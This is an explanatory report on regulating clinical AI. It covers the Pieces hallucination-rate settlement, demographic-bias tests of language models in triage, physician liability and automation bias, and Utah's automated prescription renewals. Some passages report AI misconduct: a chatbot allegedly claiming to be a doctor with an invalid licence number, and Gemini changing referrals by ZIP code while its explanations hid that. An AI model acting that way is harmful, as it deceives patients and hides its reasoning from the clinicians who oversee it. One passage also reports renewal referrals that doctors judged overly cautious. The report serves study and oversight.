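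In a statement printed in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It complains that the agreement concerned only this rate and never mentioned safety. It also correctly points out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, which is also a reason for a company to explain what it means by "severe". Pieces Technologies (2023) had earlier announced a rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The software may have become a hundred times safer since then, or the company may have changed what it counted, and a hospital couldn't tell which from the two figures.

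The settlement is formally an "assurance of voluntary compliance". It imposes no fine and lasts five years, though Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) sets out three main duties:

- When Pieces advertises a measure of its output, it must define the measure and explain how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
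- It must not mislead customers about accuracy, testing or monitoring, or hide financial arrangements with people who endorse its products.
- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, the risks to patients and staff, and any misuse that makes errors or harm more likely.

The third duty covers some of the same ground as the model cards that ONC is abolishing, but it binds only one company.

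### Proving a rare error rate

A hospital that sees a rate like this should ask how many summaries somebody checked. Suppose reviewers examine n summaries chosen at random and find no severe errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the sample must be so large that software with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

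(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000

If the reviewers find one severe error, they need about 474,000 summaries, and if they find two, about 630,000.

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one full-time reviewer more than 12 years. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough to choose from. If reviewers missed half the severe errors, they would have to check about 600,000 summaries. A company could use other software to check the summaries, but it would then need to know how often that software misses a severe error.

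Most evaluations are far smaller. In the scribe pilot described earlier, physicians formally rated 356 notes. Even if none had contained a severe error, this would only have shown that the severe error rate was below about 1 in 120. The rate that Pieces announced in 2023 is far easier to support, because about 3,000 clean summaries would be enough.

The meaning of the claim also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per sentence. Across 5.4 million summaries, a per-summary rate would mean at most about 54 severe errors, but the same rate per sentence would allow about 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences. The sample also has to come from the version on sale, since a new model could make different mistakes.

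The company's figure may still be correct, but a hospital would need to know the definition and method behind it to judge. The settlement now requires Pieces to disclose both unless an auditor supports the claim.

### Consumer protection law after Pieces

Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law, so it didn't need a statute about AI or have to settle whether the summariser was a medical device. But a law against deception mainly governs what a company tells its customers, so a developer that doesn't publish an error rate can't be accused of misstating it, however bad its summaries are.

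The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban nationally. It took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Benesch reports that the FTC put the true figure at 53%. *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (Goodman and Metrey, 2025) describes the final order, which bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence. Workado's tool isn't a medical product, but the same principle would apply to one.

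In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly steer their AI away from accurate answers. The proposal treats ordinary hallucinations as a different problem, but Hall Render's *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) notes that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

States have also sued companies that offer chatbots to the public. Kentucky sued a companion chatbot provider in January 2026, partly over minors' mental health, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*. In May, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI for the unlawful practice of medicine. A chatbot called Emilie had allegedly told an investigator that it was a doctor and given an invalid licence number. The company replied that its characters are fictional and that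 every chat carries a disclaimer (Alston & Bird's *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026)). The case will test whether a state can use medical licensing law against a chatbot's developer.

Competitors and investors can sue too. Doximity, which offers doctors an AI assistant, has accused its rival OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*. A diagnostics company formerly called Sema4 agreed to settle for $4.8 million with investors who said its AI data platform didn't exist (Law360's *Health Data Co. Inks $4.8M Settlement To End Investor Suit*). None of these disputes concerned the error rate of software that writes hospital records, so Pieces is still the closest example for a hospital buying such software.

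### Changing only the patient's identity

A model's error rate is an average, so even when the rate is correct, the model may treat some patients differently from others. Researchers look for this with a counterfactual test, in which they give a model a written case, change only the patient's described identity, and compare the answers. The models are usually large language models, the general-purpose text software behind products such as ChatGPT.

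In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to assess a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the side, vomiting and blood in the urine. They described the patient as a Black woman, a White man or one of six other combinations of race and sex, and kept every other word the same. Each model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

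This method avoids the problem with Optum's algorithm because it doesn't use past records to decide who needed care. It also helps with small groups because researchers can write hundreds of cases about patients a single hospital rarely treats.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The study tested nine models for demographic bias on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, with 32 versions of each case. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

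*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the differences:

- **Triage and treatment:** the models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment.
- **Mental health:** for LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended an assessment at about six to seven times the comparison rate.
- **Imaging:** the models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes.

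The patterns appeared in all nine models, and clinical guidelines didn't justify them. The imaging result resembles the familiar inequality in which richer patients get more tests. The other results are harder to classify because the disadvantaged groups got more care. But an unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a doctor who sends a patient with chest pain for a psychiatric assessment may take longer to find the cause.

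### Tests of newer models

Tests published in 2026 suggest that some demographic differences persist, while others have faded or were never as large as they seemed. The results vary with the model, the decision and the characteristic tested.

The evidence on race and pain is fairly reassuring. An older test had found differences in the pain treatment that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended. Young and Matthews gave the same clinician-written cases, and six of their own, to 17 newer models in 24 configurations, including one released in October 2026. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the clinician-written cases, nearly all differences in pain rating were smaller than a quarter of a point. The few differences that remained significant under a less strict correction favoured Black patients.

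The opioid results are less certain. Even in the larger set of cases, the researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points in how often models offered an opioid. A gap of 10 points, which would matter to patients, could have gone undetected.

Some models still triage men and women differently. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built about 9,300 pairs of cases from emergency records at a Boston hospital, changing the patient's gender and first name within each pair. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care. The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so about a third more often. Two others were close to even, and the fifth gave the man the less urgent rating slightly more often.

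DeepSeek's ratings were nevertheless almost equally well calibrated against actual hospital admissions for women and men, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

A patient's income and housing also still affect some models' answers. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same case of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which could mean dangerous pressure in the skull. Some versions mentioned the patient's insurance, job or housing, while others gave only a US ZIP code from a richer or poorer area.

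| Model | Emergency referrals, lowest to highest by stated circumstances | Extra referrals for poorer ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% to 73% | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% to 100% | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% to 100% | 2.0 points |

Gemini sent patients from the poorer area to the emergency department more often in all six pairs of ZIP codes. GPT did so in only two, so Wong doesn't treat its small difference as reliable. Gemini rated the danger at about 8 out of 10 whatever circumstances the patient stated. None of its 2,100 explanations in the ZIP code test mentioned income, cost or location, so a doctor reading one wouldn't have known that the address mattered.

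These studies didn't repeat Omar and colleagues' comparisons of imaging and mental health referrals, so it is uncertain whether those differences persist. Many of the models were also smaller or cheaper than their developers' best, which makes the results more relevant to high-volume products, which often use cheaper models, than to products built on the strongest ones.

### When a changed answer is only noise

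Language models' answers can change when a question is only slightly reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the model's answers changed. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence instead, 14.1% changed. The difference is too small to show that gender affected the answers.

Yang and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study of how patients' demographics and writing style affect models' treatment decisions. Once they allowed for this general sensitivity, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. But they found clear gender bias when they used the same method to test models' guesses of people's occupations from biographies, so the method can detect bias.

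In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to exam questions changed 20.3% of six models' answers. Without a comparison showing how often harmless wording changes also alter answers, it's hard to know how many of these changes reflect bias.

The direction of the changes is more informative. Random instability should lower urgency about equally often for women and men, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek lowered it twice as often for women. Rewording is also unlikely to explain a six- or sevenfold difference in mental health referrals, although smaller differences in Omar and colleagues' study deserve more caution.

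A model can also treat patients equally and still make poor recommendations. In the pain study, a small Llama model gave each of the six authored cases the same pain rating regardless of the patient's identity. On the clinician-written cases, it recommended the high opioid dose more than 90% of the time, although the clinician who wrote them had chosen the low dose in all of them. For the same White male patients, the share of high-dose recommendations ranged from 6% to 93% across the configurations. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect its patients' pain treatment far more than any racial difference the researchers measured.

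### Clinical relevance, written cases and new versions

A difference between identities is sometimes correct. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, and a man with the same pain does not. EQUITRIAGE left out obstetric cases for this reason. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether the changed detail should matter before calling a difference bias.

Poverty is a harder case because an uninsured patient may be unable to get a specialist appointment next week, while a US emergency department has to treat people whether or not they can pay. Wong accepts that sending such a patient there may be sensible. But a ZIP code describes an area, and patients were never told that the model had made an assumption about them. The symptoms also called for urgent evaluation in everyone, so Gemini failed many patients from rich areas by sending them to the emergency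 department only 58% to 72% of the time.

Written cases also fit in a paragraph, while a real record can run to hundreds of pages and reveal a patient's identity in many places. Young and Matthews drafted their six pain cases with a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. The test also measures only what the software recommends, which a doctor may reject. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that Omar and colleagues planned to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals.

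Results also change with the instructions. Wong added a sentence telling the models to judge urgency without regard to job, insurance or address. This eliminated Claude's 37-point spread across stated circumstances, reduced Gemini's from 50 points to 17, and roughly halved Gemini's ZIP code gap. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) gave every model such an instruction from the start, so its results may not apply to a clinic whose software lacks one.

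Changing one setting can alter a model's answers. When Young and Matthews switched on a DeepSeek model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Companies can also update hosted models without notice, so a clinic needs to repeat the test after an update.

### Who should test a general-purpose model?

A clinical product based on a general-purpose model has two developers. One company trains the model, and another adds instructions, connects it to patient records and sells the result to hospitals. Each could leave the testing to the other or to the hospital.

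Model developers' own terms rely heavily on professional review. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reached consumers, and required businesses to disclose that they were using AI. This review can catch an invented operation or a dangerous dose, but it is a poor safeguard against demographic bias because the professional sees one answer about one patient and can't know what the model would have recommended for someone else.

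OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, scores models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. A high score is good evidence of the general quality of the advice, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the advice changes when only the patient's identity or circumstances change. A 2024 toolbox from Google researchers addresses this more directly, as it includes pairs of questions that differ in those details.

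These evaluations can't cover every product built on a model. The firm that builds the clinical product should run the main counterfactual test, because it writes the instructions, chooses the settings and decides which parts of the record the model sees. Those choices can create or remove demographic differences in the model's output. In EQUITRIAGE, hiding the patient's name, age and gender reduced Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of agreement with human triage. Asking models to reason step by step reduced all five models' agreement with human triage, and four changed their ratings more often. The product firm can test for such effects in its own software, which the company that trained the model usually can't do.

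The model developer still has to help, because only it can retrain a closed model and it knows in advance when the model will change. It should give notice of updates and keep the old version available long enough for product firms to repeat their tests.

In the United States, the legal duty falls mainly on the hospital. A model that reads whole records takes in race, sex and age, so if it supports clinical decisions, the hospital's duties under Section 1557 probably apply. The hospital could start by asking the seller for its counterfactual results. Hall Render also suggests asking about validation methods, hallucination risk, update procedures and changes that could affect the output.

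A hospital can run a modest test itself. Young and Matthews collected about 37,000 answers from commercial services for $14.68. The larger burden is on clinicians, who have to write the cases and judge which differences in the answers are justified. The seller also has to allow test patients in its system. A small practice may not have the resources for this, but many others that use the same product could reuse one hospital's cases.

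Independent researchers can compare finished products with their underlying models. In July 2026, a benchmark called NOHARM tested the Doximity and OpenEvidence assistants and general models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 1,100 real cases, using about 13,000 physician annotations to score the answers for potential harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity ranked first, but OpenEvidence disputed its own score and objected to retesting software that can retain the questions. For the same reason, a reliable public test of bias would need some unpublished cases.

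A hospital that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model takes on the work a product firm would otherwise do, including testing. When a doctor pastes a case into a public chatbot, probably nobody has tested that use. The hospital can forbid this, but staff are more likely to comply if it also gives them a tested product.

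## Physicians who follow or overrule the software

The practitioner decides whether to act on the output of whatever software the hospital supplies. Model developers' terms, the FDA's exemption for decision support and the EU's oversight rules all rely on the practitioner to catch the software's errors at that point. If a patient is injured anyway, a US court would judge the practitioner under ordinary negligence law.

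### One scan, four outcomes

Suppose a 70-year-old who takes a blood thinner falls and hits their head. A CT scan shows a small bleed in the brain. The hospital's software checks the scan for bleeding, and a radiologist reads the scan and writes the report.

| | Radiologist follows the software | Radiologist overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right (it marks the bleed) | The patient gets treatment, and there is no claim | The report misses the bleed, and the patient may sue |
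| Software is wrong (it marks nothing) | The report misses the bleed, and the patient may sue | The patient gets treatment, and there is no claim |

In both cases that can lead to a claim, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported the bleed. The software's output is evidence on that question but isn't conclusive.

If the radiologist and the software both missed the bleed, the software's miss isn't a complete defence, because reading the scan was the radiologist's job. It may still help the radiologist show that the bleed was hard to see. If the software marked the bleed, the patient's lawyer can show the jury an image with the bleed circled. The radiologist would then have to explain why a careful reader could have taken it for something harmless. A note written at the time would be much more convincing than a recollection three years later.

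Following a false alarm can also cause harm. If the software marks a harmless calcium deposit and the radiologist reports it as a bleed, doctors may stop the patient's blood thinner, and the patient may have a stroke. Whether the radiologist followed or overruled the software, the patient must also prove that the error caused the injury. If a radiologist carelessly missed a bleed that was untreatable anyway, the mistake didn't cause the injury.

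### Why doctors are safest with standard care

A physician's liability for a treatment decision depends less on whether the software is right than on whether its advice matches accepted practice. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the combinations of these two factors in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose guidelines recommend 10 mg of a drug, but the software recommends 20 mg for a particular patient.

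- If 20 mg is right and the doctor prescribes it, the patient does well.
- If 20 mg is right and the doctor prescribes 10 mg, the patient does worse, but the doctor is probably not liable because 10 mg is the accepted dose.
- If 20 mg is wrong and the doctor prescribes it, the patient is injured and the doctor is probably liable.
- If 20 mg is wrong and the doctor prescribes 10 mg, nobody is harmed.

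In the other four combinations, the software recommends the usual 10 mg. Only two of the eight are likely to make the doctor liable, and in both the doctor wrongly departed from standard care.

A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to use software only to confirm what guidelines recommend. Price and colleagues worried that patients would then lose the benefit of software that is better than the guidelines. The incentive is weaker for the CT scan, because guidelines don't specify whether a particular grey patch is blood.

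### When careful practice starts to require AI

The standard of care changes as medical practice changes. Expert witnesses tell the court what careful practitioners do, so once most radiologists use a bleed detector, a radiologist who works without one may need to explain why. Price and colleagues expected that AI might eventually become part of the standard in this way.

Courts occasionally require a precaution before a profession has adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although few owners had fitted them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's supreme court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test that their profession reserved for older people. Such rulings are rare in medicine, where courts usually give great weight to professional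 custom. A court would be most likely to follow these precedents for software that is cheap, widely available and supported by good trials.

Breast screening may come closest to a case where working without AI would be careless. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that in MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A screening programme that ignored such results for years would need to justify doing so. But the trial tested one product in one country's screening system, so it doesn't show that a clinic elsewhere would be careless to work without a different product.

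### Dividing the liability

A patient with a missed bleed might sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer together.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but many US radiologists are contractors, which complicates a claim against the hospital. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for instance if it chose an unsuitable alert threshold, ignored reports of faults, or gave radiologists too many scans to read carefully.

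A claim against the developer would probably rely on product liability, the law on defective goods. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, explain why such a claim is difficult when nobody can say how a model reached its output. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, whereas the EU has settled the point by statute. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the developer of a medical product generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. If the developer warned radiologists that its software misses small bleeds, the blame shifts towards the radiologists.

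FDA authorisation probably won't protect most developers from state-law claims. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval, the strict route for high-risk devices, blocks many of these claims, but that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. Nearly all AI devices have come through 510(k).

Sullivan and Schweikart discuss "common enterprise" liability as an alternative. Everyone involved in making and using the software would share the cost of an injury, so the patient wouldn't have to prove which of them made the mistake. But a careful hospital would have to pay for a developer's carelessness unless it could recover the money from the developer afterwards.

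No US verdict appears to have decided whether a doctor should have followed or overruled diagnostic AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) found 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software, but most concerned older kinds of software. In one of the closest cases, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a confusing order screen in a hospital's software had delayed a patient's oxygen monitoring after surgery. The family sued the supplier over the screen's design, so the case shows that a developer can be a realistic target for a lawsuit even when a doctor entered the order.

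### What mock jurors think

Without verdicts, the best evidence on how juries might react comes from experiments. In one, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and to judge whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, a company that sells AI radiology software, describes the five versions of each story. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

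| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists looked considerably worse when they overruled a correct AI than when they worked without one. An AI that made the same mistake gave them little protection, since the differences from the no-AI version were small enough to be due to chance. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists face "a real potential for legal repercussions" when they miss something the AI caught.

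AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the error rates, though the effect was much larger for the bleed than for the cancer. The error rate is relevant because if half of all marks are false alarms, a careful radiologist has to dismiss many of them, and a jury that sees only the one correct mark will get the wrong impression. A radiologist's lawyer would want the software's positive predictive value at the radiologist's hospital, which is available only if someone has measured it.

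In 2026 the same group tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how jurors judge a mistake. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, causing irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the result. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second. AJMC (2026) notes that the benefit may not extend to cases where the AI also misses the abnormality.

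The percentages are poor forecasts of verdicts because these participants only read a short scenario, while real juries hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. The comparisons between versions are more useful because the scenarios were the same apart from the details being tested.

### What medical boards ask

Licensing boards have mostly placed responsibility on the doctor. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license physicians across the United States, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under the report, physicians who use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its output and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation. Accepting output without applying any judgement would breach their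 professional duty.

Doctors remain responsible even if a hospital or other employer supplies the AI, as Payne (2024) explains in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*. The group's report is nonbinding, but JD Supra points out that the boards behind it can discipline physicians. New Mexico's board adopted its own *Artificial Intelligence Policy* in November 2024, and its expectations of doctors also apply "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". Texas has gone further and made review of AI-generated records a statutory duty.

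Medical associations accept that doctors should review AI but want others to share the liability. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI, which works without a doctor's interpretation, are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it. It also holds that if an organisation requires doctors to use a system and the doctors can't reduce the risk themselves, the organisation should be liable.

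These policies differ most when a hospital switches on a tool without asking its doctors. The FSMB's approach gives doctors a reason to stay alert but gives the hospital less reason to choose a good tool.

### Can doctors catch the errors?

A duty to review software output protects patients only if reviewers notice when the output is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute breathing failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

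The clinicians first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in three others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were coloured areas on the X-ray showing what had influenced the model.

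| | Change in accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased models often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning to physicians. With the explanations, physicians regained only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This supports the criticism Ghassemi and colleagues had made of such explanations two years earlier.

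The figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a model has to be. If a share q of cases came from the biased model and the rest from the standard one, clinicians using AI without explanations would break even with those using none when

2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

so q is about 0.20. If more than one case in five came from the biased model, these clinicians would have done better without AI. The cases were written for a survey, and the researchers made the bias severe, so the threshold in a hospital could be quite different.

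Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

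Language models have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only correct recommendations. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't stop the errors from lowering doctors' scores.

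Doctors can also make too little use of good advice from software. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Telling doctors to trust software less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Doctors need to know when the software is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach.

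### Is the duty to catch errors fair?

These experiments support an argument against making the practitioner answer for the software's mistakes:

1. It is unfair to hold people responsible for failing to do something they couldn't reasonably have done.
2. Practitioners who see a wrong output often fail to notice the error, even when they are trained and paying attention.
3. A duty to catch every such error therefore holds them responsible for failures they often couldn't have avoided.

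Elish (2019) calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The doctor takes the blame, which protects the company that built the software and the hospital that bought it.

Negligence law partly addresses the argument because it requires reasonable care, not perfection. If the same output would have misled most careful radiologists, a radiologist who was misled may not have been negligent. But jurors know the patient's outcome, and the mock-juror results suggest that they may judge a missed mark harshly. If the radiologist wins, the patient may receive nothing, which is unfair to the patient.

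The second premise also needs qualifying, because the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still got nearly half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. A doctor who approves every output without looking at the scan could easily have done better by looking. The argument is therefore a good objection to a duty to catch every error, but a weak one to a duty to look at the scan.

Better training is the cheapest remedy, but the trial in Pakistan makes it hard to rely on. Teaching physicians the weaknesses of a specific product may work better than a general course. A radiologist who knows that the bleed detector often misses blood near the skull can check that area every time. This kind of training requires the developer to disclose the product's weaknesses.

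Changing how the software presents its results seems more promising. If radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence that first reading, and the 2026 experiment suggests that jurors would give radiologists credit for working this way. But if the second look adds one minute to each of 80 scans a day, the radiologist loses an hour and 20 minutes, and much of the software's appeal is that it saves time. A hospital could reserve double reading for the scans where a miss would do the most harm.

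Another reply is to make developers pay for the software's errors. They know the most about its weaknesses and can spread the cost across all their customers. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, already carries malpractice insurance for its product's diagnoses. Developer liability works well when the software makes the whole decision. When a doctor can overrule the software, the developer will say that the doctor should have done so. The developer also can't control whether a hospital sets a poor threshold or gives its radiologists twice as many scans as they can read.

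A fairer division would make each party responsible for what it can control. The radiologist would answer for reading the scan and giving a reason for overruling the software's mark, the hospital for the workload, settings and local testing, and the developer for weaknesses it did not disclose. US negligence law can produce roughly this result when an injured patient sues all three, but this may take years of litigation and several expert witnesses.

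### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Human review matters less if no doctor sees the decision before it takes effect. Utah is testing this arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

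A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list originally had 192 permitted drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. The state later removed two, the heart rhythm drug flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

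Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move to phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

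The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after its January 2026 launch, so a doctor had approved every renewal up to then. The agreement's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

### What five months of results show

The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a new laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%. In total, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors thought 31% of the AI's referrals were overly cautious.

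The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A fair test would also have sent a sample of approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered. If automation bias affected them as it did the clinicians in Jabbour's study, some of the agreement reflects deference to the AI. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation, which could test this by having doctors assess cases without seeing the AI's recommendation.

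According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The comparison is sensible because doctors often differ over whether a patient needs another test. But two doctors who disagree about a blood test may both be acting safely, and the rate of agreement doesn't measure how often a renewal would have harmed someone. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report about three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. It also passed on Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most.

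The early phases are also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. The chance that 250 renewals include no dangerous one is

(1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

so 78% of the time, perfect reviewers would find nothing wrong in the first 250. Even after 1,250 renewals, the chance of a clean record would be about 29%. In phase 3, a 10% sample would include only about one in ten of the dangerous renewals, and a doctor would see each one after the patient could already have collected the drug.

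A second Utah pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions, has clearer targets. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The two pilots may count agreement differently, but Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both targets.

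### Who answers for a renewal nobody reviewed

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The state says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, under which the state's licensing division won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In phase 3, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case and whom the division has agreed not to discipline for it.

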